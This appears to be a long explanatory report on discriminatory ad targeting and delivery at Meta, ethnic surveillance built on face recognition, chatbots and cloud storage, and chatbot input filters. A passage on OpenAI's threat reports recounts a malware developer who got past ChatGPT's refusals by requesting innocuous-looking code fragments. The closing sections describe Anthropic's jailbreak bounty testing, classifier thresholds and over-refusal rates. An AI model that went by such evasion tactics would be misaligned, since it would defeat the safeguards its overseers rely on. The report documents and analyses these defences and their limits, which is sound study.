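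Advertisers may still be able to get around the restrictions by uploading customer lists. Meta does not ban these lists altogether, since it lets developers check whether a list is eligible for a restricted campaign. In an experiment described below, researchers ran declared housing ads to lists they had selected from voter records by race and sex. Their lists were balanced, but a landlord could try to upload an unbalanced one.

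### Audiences built without protected fields

Under the settlement, Facebook also replaced lookalike audiences with "Special Ad Audiences" for housing, employment and credit ads. Facebook normally builds lookalike audiences by finding people who share "common qualities" with those on an advertiser's list. The new tool could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, postcode, or the "interested in" field of a profile. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study, and it also drew on people's online behaviour.

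Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences less biased. They used public voter records from New York to build lists of 10,000 people whose share of men ranged from 0% to 100%. From each list they created an ordinary lookalike audience and a Special Ad Audience, each covering 1% of US users. They then showed both audiences the same plain ad for Google Search and recorded who saw it.

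When the list contained only women, the ordinary audience was 96.1% women and the Special Ad Audience 91.2%. When it contained only men, the ordinary audience was over 99% men and the Special Ad Audience over 95%. The results for age were similar. From a list of people aged 18 to 24, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22. Facebook does not report race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues used a less direct method to measure it, and found that Special Ad Audiences could be skewed by race too.

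Facebook's tool could omit sex and still find people who behaved like the women on the list, since online behaviour contains many proxies for sex, like career gaps in a CV. Removing the fields reduced the bias slightly, by about five percentage points for the all-women list. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement.

An advertiser could exploit this deliberately by uploading a list of men, but an employer could also largely exclude women and older people without meaning to. Sapiezynski and colleagues acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook employees. The resulting audience was mostly men aged 25 to 34.

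### Skewed delivery without discriminatory targeting

Ali and colleagues studied how Facebook delivers ads after the advertiser has chosen a target audience. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which received millions of views. They compared ads with the same target audience, so any difference in who saw them had to arise during delivery.

The researchers' job ads reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. With the same targeting and budget, some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. These figures cover only the researchers' own ads, so they can't be used to estimate how large the skew is for housing or job ads in general.

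Part of the cause is the auction that Facebook holds each time it can show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose that a sawmill bids 2 for a click on its job ad, which has a quality score of 0.02, and that the best competing ad has a total value of 0.06. Facebook predicts that a certain man has a 3% chance of clicking and a certain woman a 1% chance. The figures are invented:

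- Man: 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08, so the job ad wins.
- Woman: 2 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04, so the competing ad wins.

The sawmill wants to reach both the man and the woman, but only the man sees the job ad. If Facebook makes similar predictions about many men and women, the ad's audience will be mostly male.

Ali and colleagues found evidence that Facebook makes such predictions automatically from the ad's content. They made stereotypically male and female images over 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. The ads reached different audiences depending on the hidden image, which viewers could not have been reacting to.

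Competition between advertisers also affects who sees an ad. With identical ads and targeting, the audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high budgets. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an employer with a small budget will lose more of the auctions to show ads to women.

When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, partly over ad delivery, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system caused discrimination. Experiments by Ali and colleagues provided such evidence. Meta later acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or postcode.

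### Why only one of these failures is misuse

A landlord who chooses a proxy to keep out an ethnic group is using the targeting tool for a purpose that Meta forbids but could have predicted. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse, specifically discriminatory repurposing. The sawmill advertised a job to everyone, as Meta intended, so it did not misuse the tool. Meta's own predictions and prices skewed the ad's delivery. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) likewise separates "potential advertiser misuse" of targeting from researchers' concerns about delivery.

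The difference between skewed delivery and proxy targeting could also matter under the AI Act, which lists placing targeted job ads as a high-risk use. Skewed delivery is a risk of intended use, so Article 9 clearly requires a provider to adopt measures against it. Article 9 requires measures against proxy targeting only if the broad reading of it is correct.

Removing fields does not reliably fix either failure. An advertiser can often discriminate through a proxy among the remaining options. Skewed delivery does not depend on the advertiser's choices, so deleting an age or sex menu leaves Facebook's predictions unchanged. Sapiezynski and colleagues confirmed this with Special Ad Audiences. They advertised two jobs to the same audience, balanced by age and sex, and the ad for artificial intelligence jobs reached mostly young men while the ad for supermarket jobs reached mostly middle-aged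 women.

An advertiser could also exploit skewed delivery. Ali and colleagues found that the image alone could largely determine whether men or women saw an ad. An employer who wanted only male applicants could use a stereotypically male picture, leave the audience open to everyone and rely on Facebook to show the ad mostly to men. Meta could not tell this employer from one that simply liked the picture, but it could measure who saw the ad.

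### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled with it at the same time. It was the department's first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to its announcement. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who received housing ads. Under the terms on the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also agreed not to give housing advertisers any targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected by the Act.

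Cormican (2022) explained to developers in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that Meta had chosen to withdraw Special Ad Audiences for employment and credit ads as well. The tool, designed to prevent discrimination by omitting protected fields, had lasted about three years.

The settlement also required Meta to correct ad delivery, so the company built the Variance Reduction System (VRS). *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) describes how Meta introduced the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and for US employment and credit ads later that year. Austin, a Meta vice-president, wrote that the industry's approach to fairness was still evolving but that the company could not wait for a consensus.

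The system compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ad views, or impressions, that people in the target audience received on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which means one impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

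To calculate this, Meta needs the information that the earlier restrictions withheld from advertisers. It takes gender from people's profiles and estimates race from their surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the measurements to protect privacy. The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or gender.

When an ad's audience starts to differ from the eligible audience, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in some auctions. In the sawmill example, multiplying the bid for the woman by 2.5 gives 5 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.07, which beats the competing ad, though the sawmill may pay more to reach her. Halving the bid for the man instead gives 1 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, and he no longer sees the ad either. Both changes remove the inequality, but the woman sees the job ad only if the system raises the bid for her.

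The system doesn't correct proxy targeting, because it compares an ad's actual audience with the audience the advertiser chose. If a landlord selects an audience that is 95% white and 95% of the ad's impressions go to white people, the variance is zero.

### Reported results

Meta's targets specify the share of housing ads that must stay below a given variance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays and that the Justice Department accepted, checks the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024. For housing ads with at least 300 impressions, it reports:

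| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Required share of ads | Achieved share of ads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% |

Meta met every target, though by little more than one percentage point for race at the 10% limit. Nearly a fifth of the ads still exceeded that limit. Guidehouse noted several problems, including undersized samples of the eligible audience and some ads missing from the calculation, but concluded that they did not change the outcome. Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied and did not run its own ads.

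Imana and colleagues ran 36 experiments of their own. In each, they ran two copies of the same ad for a day, with a budget of $20 per copy, and declared only one as housing so that the system would apply to it. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy went to a separate list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex.

Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 experiments that measured it. With the system, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance for gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 experiments without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio from the average results of the ads that used the system, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But the change in the audience did not depend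 on that estimate. The share of Black viewers for the hair-product ad fell from 60–65% to 43–44% with the system.

The system brought this improvement, but on average, ads using it reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of the six experiments with the hair-product ad, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less, an effect called "levelling down".

The correction also seemed weaker for the other ads to which Meta voluntarily extended it. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as employment or credit, 55–60% of its viewers were Black, much closer to the result with no correction. They tested only one ad this way, so the result may not hold for others. The settlement's targets applied only to housing, and Meta had no legal duty to meet them elsewhere.

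### Gaps in the settlement's targets

The targets count impressions, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly equal. They also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, so Meta could in principle meet them by correcting small ads and leaving the largest uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from 32,867 political ads, assuming that housing ads have a similar range of sizes. If Meta left out the largest 19%, as one of the targets for race would allow, 78.9% of impressions would go uncorrected. The researchers did not show that Meta did this, but they recommended that the reviewer check for it.

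Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide based on the same research, points out that the system covers only race and gender. It does not correct for disability, national origin, or combinations such as race and gender together. It also does not cover age, even though the 2019 settlement removed age targeting.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of experiments, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. But an advertiser would have to select people by race and sex, which removing the fields is meant to prevent. The researchers suggest that Meta could divide the budget itself, using the estimates of race it already makes.

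### Litigation and the position in 2026

Education ads are outside Meta's special categories, so neither the targeting restrictions nor the correction of delivery applies to them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) developed a way to test the delivery of these ads for racial discrimination in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Princeton researchers found that Meta showed ads for public schools disproportionately to white users.

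In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., under local human rights and consumer law. It alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black people and ads for public non-profit universities towards white people. The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, written by the organisation's lawyers. The ruling did not decide whether Meta discriminated. The suit concerns how Meta delivers ads, so the Equal Rights Center does not need to show that any college misused the targeting tools.

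The targeting restrictions remain in force, and in January 2025 Meta extended them in the United States from credit to financial products and services generally. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that Meta's help page on the special categories was still online in September 2026.

It is less clear whether the Variance Reduction System still runs. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, and there is no clear public record of what Meta has done since. Meta's developer rules, updated a month before that date, list the removed options but do not mention the system. An outside researcher could still look for the system's effect by repeating the paired test, which cost $40 per pair and used only tools available to ordinary advertisers.

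## General tools used for ethnic surveillance

Governments can use face-recognition software, chatbots and cloud storage to watch people because of their ethnic origin. The companies that sell these products often know less about what their customers do than Meta, which could measure who saw a housing ad because the ad ran on its own platform. The maker of a camera system with an alarm for one ethnic group knows what the alarm is for. A chatbot company can read a user's requests but can't follow what the user does with the answers. A cloud company usually knows who its customer is and how much data the customer stores, but it may have promised not to look at the data.

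### Ethnic alarms built into a product

The Chinese technology company Huawei and the face-recognition company Megvii tested an alarm for detecting Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group in north-western China, according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). IPVM, a research organisation that covers video surveillance, found a confidential test report from January 2018 on Huawei's public website. Huawei had supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform, and Megvii the software. Huawei recorded that the software had passed tests of dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert". The software also passed a test of determining a person's ethnicity from their face.

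Developers have to build such an alert deliberately. They normally train the software on faces that people have labelled by ethnicity, and someone then writes the rule that sends an alert when the label is "Uyghur". Two companies named and tested this function, which is good evidence of the product's intended purpose. If police switched it on, they would be using the product as designed, and calling that misuse would shift responsibility from the maker to the customer.

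A tool that estimates ethnicity in general is harder to classify than an alarm that goes off for only one group. A developer might use the estimates to check whether face recognition works equally well for different groups, but it is difficult to think of a similar reason for the alarm.

Huawei told IPVM that this was simply a test with no real-world application, and that it supplied only general-purpose products for such tests. It later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. Megvii said its products were not designed or customised to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the findings "purely slander" and said that the country's use of facial recognition prevented crime and did not target any ethnic group.

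The document does not show that any police force used this particular combination of products, so Huawei may be right about that. Megvii's denial is much harder to reconcile with the test that its software passed. IPVM had also identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used software to detect Uyghur faces, and reported that China's three largest makers of security cameras all offered such software. *China*, a Washington Post article (Dou and Harwell, 2020), described marketing documents for surveillance products that Huawei had developed with dozens of security contractors. The documents promoted some of these products as able to identify a person's ethnicity.

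The same system ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4 chips, which are general-purpose parts that anyone could buy. IPVM could not establish whether Nvidia knew about the alarm. Nvidia had promoted these chips for Huawei's video product in 2017, so it could expect customers to use them for surveillance. The ethnic alarm was a feature of Megvii's product but would be a misuse of Nvidia's. Huawei also supplied general equipment, but it had tested the alarm and recorded the result, so it could not plausibly claim to be as remote from the alarm as a chip supplier.

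Input controls are of little use here because the customer doesn't have to type or upload anything unusual. The maker could leave out the alarm. If it won't, a component supplier that learns of the alarm can refuse to help test or install it.

### OpenAI's bans on surveillance planning

A chatbot company is in a different position because users decide what to use its product for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), an October case study, describes a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people in this category travelled. OpenAI noted that the user had not otherwise defined the category. It believed the user was probably connected to a Chinese government entity and banned the account.

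The user asked for a general proposal and did not ask ChatGPT to help build the tool. OpenAI does not report a refusal in this case or specify how much of the proposal ChatGPT wrote. The company could not confirm what technology the user had in mind, or whether any government body had used such a tool.

OpenAI banned another user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, for what the user described as extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. ChatGPT did not do the scanning. Other users asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers.

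OpenAI does not explain what first drew its attention to these accounts. Its full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes its general method of looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately. OpenAI does this because many requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or creating a website, fall into a "gray zone" where they may be part of an abusive project or ordinary work.

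One of the report's hacking cases is an example of such a pattern. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for separate pieces of code that also had legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. The developer used several accounts and worked on the same code across many conversations. OpenAI also saw the people behind the accounts post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups.

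OpenAI called its findings on China a limited snapshot. They come from a selection of the accounts it had caught, and the activity seemed to come from individual users rather than whole institutions. Nobody outside these operations knows how many similar accounts OpenAI missed, so the recall of its investigations cannot be calculated.

The threat reports from 2026 contain comparable cases, though these did not centre on an ethnic group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status reports described a much wider effort to silence critics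 of the Chinese government, involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned about this wider effort from an editing job that could have looked like routine office work.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes another group of banned accounts, probably from China, that mainly produced comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy and tariffs but also asked for help designing systems to monitor social media.

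Banning an account is less effective when the user already has another model. In OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025), users asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for social media monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*, one of those models appears to have been a version of Llama. Meta did not confirm this, and replied that Llama would be only one of many models available to such users, including Chinese ones. Meta lets people download Llama, so it can't ban them from using a copy they already have.

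### When the wording reveals nothing

The Uyghur proposal was relatively easy to recognise because it named the group. Suppose instead that a police office compiles a list of people by ethnic origin and records only their identity numbers. A programmer then asks a chatbot to design a database that checks the numbers on travel bookings against a list and sends a message when it finds a match. A health agency could make the same request to trace passengers exposed to measles. The police office selects people by ethnicity before anyone uses the chatbot, and the chatbot company never receives the list.

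The same problem affects many ordinary computing tasks:

| Task | Harmless use | Discriminatory use | What the company would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match bookings to a list | Warn passengers about an infection | Track the movements of an ethnic group | How someone compiled the list |
| Transcribe phone calls | Check a company's customer service | Search the intercepted calls of one population | Whose calls they are and how the customer obtained them |
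| Translate messages | Help an aid agency answer requests | Look for critics within a minority | Who wrote the messages and what happens to them |
| Store audio files | Keep a radio station's archive | Keep a population's private conversations | What the recordings contain |

The trade-off is the same as for a filter on career gaps. A filter that blocks requests naming ethnic groups near words such as "track" would miss the database request, while one that blocks requests to match two lists would affect almost every business that uses a database.

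The company could ask what the database is for. The police programmer can lie, but if the company later discovers the lie, it has a clear reason to close the account. The company may also learn the purpose from later requests, for instance if the programmer pastes in a sample of the list to fix an error.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military's phone archive

Cloud storage raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The reporters relied on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

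Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects, while Azure allowed it to store the calls of millions. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

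How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021, and its engineers then worked with the unit on a separate area within Azure. Microsoft said that the work concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had not known about any surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the project was but could easily guess, because the unit had said it was storing audio files and had run out of space. Hasnain's *‘A million calls an hour’* quotes the Guardian's article as saying that Microsoft engineers seem to have understood that the data would include raw intelligence.

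The Israeli military responded that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it acted under international law to counter terrorism. After publication, it added that Microsoft was not working with it to store or process data and had not done so in the past. Microsoft's later findings are hard to reconcile with this denial.

People also disagree about whether the programme was ethnic discrimination. The unit collected the calls of a whole population, most of whom it had no particular reason to suspect, but Israel says the programme's purpose was security. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians whatever the motive, so the company did not have to settle this question. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a ban on discrimination, because a company can assess the scale of surveillance without proving why the customer chose those people.

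### What Microsoft could check without reading the data

Microsoft (2025) had already published the results of one review in May. After interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it reported finding no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds supplied by other companies.

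After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review, with technical help from a consulting firm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He emphasised that nobody had opened the ministry's files. The reviewers had found evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

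AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had informed Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms. Smith's public statement did not go quite that far, understandably, since the reviewers had not looked at the recordings.

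Both reviews avoided customer data, but only the later one led Microsoft to act. An important difference was that the reporters had given Microsoft what it called "additional and precise allegations", so the later reviewers knew which unit, location and type of data to look for. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

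A rough calculation shows what a cloud company might learn from billing records alone. Suppose that a call centre has 1,000 staff and records each of them for six hours a day, 250 days a year:

- Audio recorded each year: 1,000 × 6 × 250 = 1.5 million hours
- Time needed to fill the equivalent of 200 million hours: 200 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 133 years

Few ordinary businesses could produce that much audio, so the company should question a customer that stores it. But the same number of terabytes could hold drone video or satellite images. The company can use the volume to decide when to ask, but it needs an honest customer, a witness or access to the files to learn what they contain.

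### What happened after Microsoft acted

Unit 8200 seems to have moved the archive before Microsoft disabled anything. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's report, cites intelligence sources who said that the data, up to 8,000 terabytes, left the Netherlands within days of the August article and that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the reporters' questions about this.

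*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said that the unit had backed up the data and that its operations had suffered no damage. The officials had an interest in saying so, but their claim is plausible given the early transfer. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies (Human Rights Watch, *Palestine*, 2025). Microsoft kept the defence ministry as a customer.

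In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Globes estimated that defence units had by then moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

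Microsoft completed its inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said that Covington's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised stronger reviews before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change, closer attention to employees who hold security clearances from other countries, and more guidance for staff. It had also created a channel for employees to report concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that the summary leaves out the departures at Microsoft Israel.

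On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups, the Rights Forum and Ekō, filed a further complaint, asking the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app through which Palestinians apply for permits to travel, work or receive medical treatment. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026), which is sympathetic to the complaint, reports that the app collects fingerprints and photographs, and that people must send a selfie and their location to prove they have returned. The Israeli body that runs the app replied that it is "entirely voluntary" and that the same services are available in other ways. Microsoft said it would investigate and answer any questions from regulators.

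Outsiders can examine this case more easily than the phone archive. Amnesty International's technologists analysed the app's connections and found that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands processed requests for functions ranging from monitoring to authentication. Microsoft could study the same app without opening its customer's files, so its privacy commitments are a weaker reason for not knowing what the app does.

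### Customer checks, contracts and investigations

A company can do most to prevent this kind of misuse before it signs a contract. Microsoft knew it was dealing with an intelligence unit, and it could have asked what the unit planned to store. Asking does not expose anyone's files, and a customer has more reason to answer while it still wants the contract. An intelligence agency may refuse for reasons of secrecy, so the company also has to decide in advance which services it will sell to a customer that won't explain how it will use them. It might provide protection against cyberattacks, for example, but not bulk storage or transcription.

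Customer checks work less well for chatbots. Several of the users OpenAI banned had connected through VPNs, which hide a person's location, and OpenAI could only infer who they worked for. Requiring all users to prove their identity would make such accounts harder to open, but it would also create a record of the dissidents and journalists these governments want to find. A company could instead limit identity checks to large customers and those who build the model into their own products, but that would not have stopped an individual official from drafting a proposal.

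Microsoft's contract terms did little to prevent the misuse. The unit reportedly began storing the calls in 2022, about three years before Microsoft disabled its services. A contract can also make enforcement harder. According to Globes, Amazon and Google are believed to have agreed to terms that make it difficult for them to cancel their contracts with the Israeli government unilaterally. A more useful contract would let an independent auditor inspect the customer's use after a credible allegation, so that the company could learn whether the allegation was true without reading the data itself.

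OpenAI's investigations revealed more because it could examine what its users had typed. But investigators who look for abuse in ambiguous cases will sometimes read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. The intrusion on privacy would be greater for cloud storage, where hospitals and law firms keep confidential information about patients and clients. If Microsoft searched every customer's files for signs of surveillance, it would itself be carrying out a form of mass surveillance. It can intrude less by starting with billing records and staff reports, and asking for access to content only when these give specific grounds for suspicion.

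Outside reporters revealed both the Huawei test and the phone archive. Journalists can speak to people the company can't reach, but they depend on leaks and on sources who take personal risks, and their reports usually come late. Microsoft's new reporting channel could bring some of this information to the company sooner. Microsoft engineers had been in daily contact with Unit 8200, so some may have known enough to raise a concern. The channel will help less if the employees who know most are bound by a foreign security clearance or sympathise with the customer.

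### How easily a customer can switch

When a company withdraws a service, it ends its contribution to the surveillance, and any further effect depends on how hard the service is to replace. Someone who wants a surveillance proposal can switch to another chatbot or a downloaded model within minutes. Moving thousands of terabytes takes more money and planning, and few companies can store that much, so a refusal by all of them would be a real obstacle. But a source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been significantly cheaper for the unit than using Azure, which suggests that it might have had an alternative even then.

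The August article gave Unit 8200 seven weeks' warning before Microsoft announced its decision. A company that suspects serious misuse could freeze new uploads while it investigates, although this would harm the customer if the allegation proved false. Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

Berger worries that if companies often cut off security agencies, governments will avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, and might build systems that no outside company can switch off. Berger also asks which products a company should withhold, since an agency that can't use Azure for surveillance may still use Word, Excel or Windows. One answer is to consider how much each product contributes to the surveillance. A spreadsheet adds little and is easy to replace, whereas the unit reportedly turned to Azure because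 it could not store an entire population's calls on its own servers.

Shared standards would make switching harder, but the large cloud companies show little sign of having them. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon to ask how they were keeping their own human rights promises. Neither gave a substantive answer, and Amazon did not acknowledge the letter.

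## Input filters on general-purpose chatbots

An input filter acts before the chatbot answers, whereas OpenAI banned the surveillance planners only after they had used ChatGPT. Filters work best when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. They work much less well against discrimination.

Anthropic, the US company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published detailed figures on its filters. In 2025 it introduced Constitutional Classifiers, meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in 2026 it published a cheaper successor.

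### From a written policy to a blocked request

A filter starts with a written policy, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their constitution for chemical weapons forbids topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. It also lists permitted topics, including common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The permitted list is essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, because a filter trained only on forbidden examples may flag chemistry in general.

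The developer then needs examples labelled as harmful or harmless. Anthropic had a language model without safety training write questions and answers on each topic in the policy, so each example's topic determined its label. Anthropic also translated and reworded these examples to make them more varied, generated simulated attacks, and added harmless texts from contractors.

The developer uses these examples to train a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves language models. In a hypothetical case, a question about storing bleach might score 0.02, a student's question about why a treaty bans a certain chemical 0.35, and a request to purify that chemical 0.96. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block only the last request, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 would also block the student's question.

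The developer must also decide what to do with requests that score above the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request to Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model, usually goes to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and the user sees a notice when it happens. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The checks also cover files and web search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's own message is harmless. A filter can also escalate a doubtful request to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

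### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a field. They invited 405 people to try, and about 183 actively participated. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, a figure based partly on self-reported time.

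None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Anthropic later wrote in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that participants in a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which the 2025 paper does not report.

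The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only. They expanded the list of permitted topics, switched to a smaller model and reset the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits. For example, the filter could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on one collection of longer conversations.

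This version of the filter blocked over 95% of a set of simulated attacks it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for Claude without the filter. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

The 95% is recall on attacks that Anthropic generated, and real attackers may behave differently. Nobody can measure recall on real traffic directly, because the harmful requests a filter misses look like ordinary ones in its records. Outside testing helps. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how two government bodies tested several versions of the classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

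### A cheaper system in two stages

The 2025 system checked the user's request and Claude's answer separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then the answer alongside it as Claude writes. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run.

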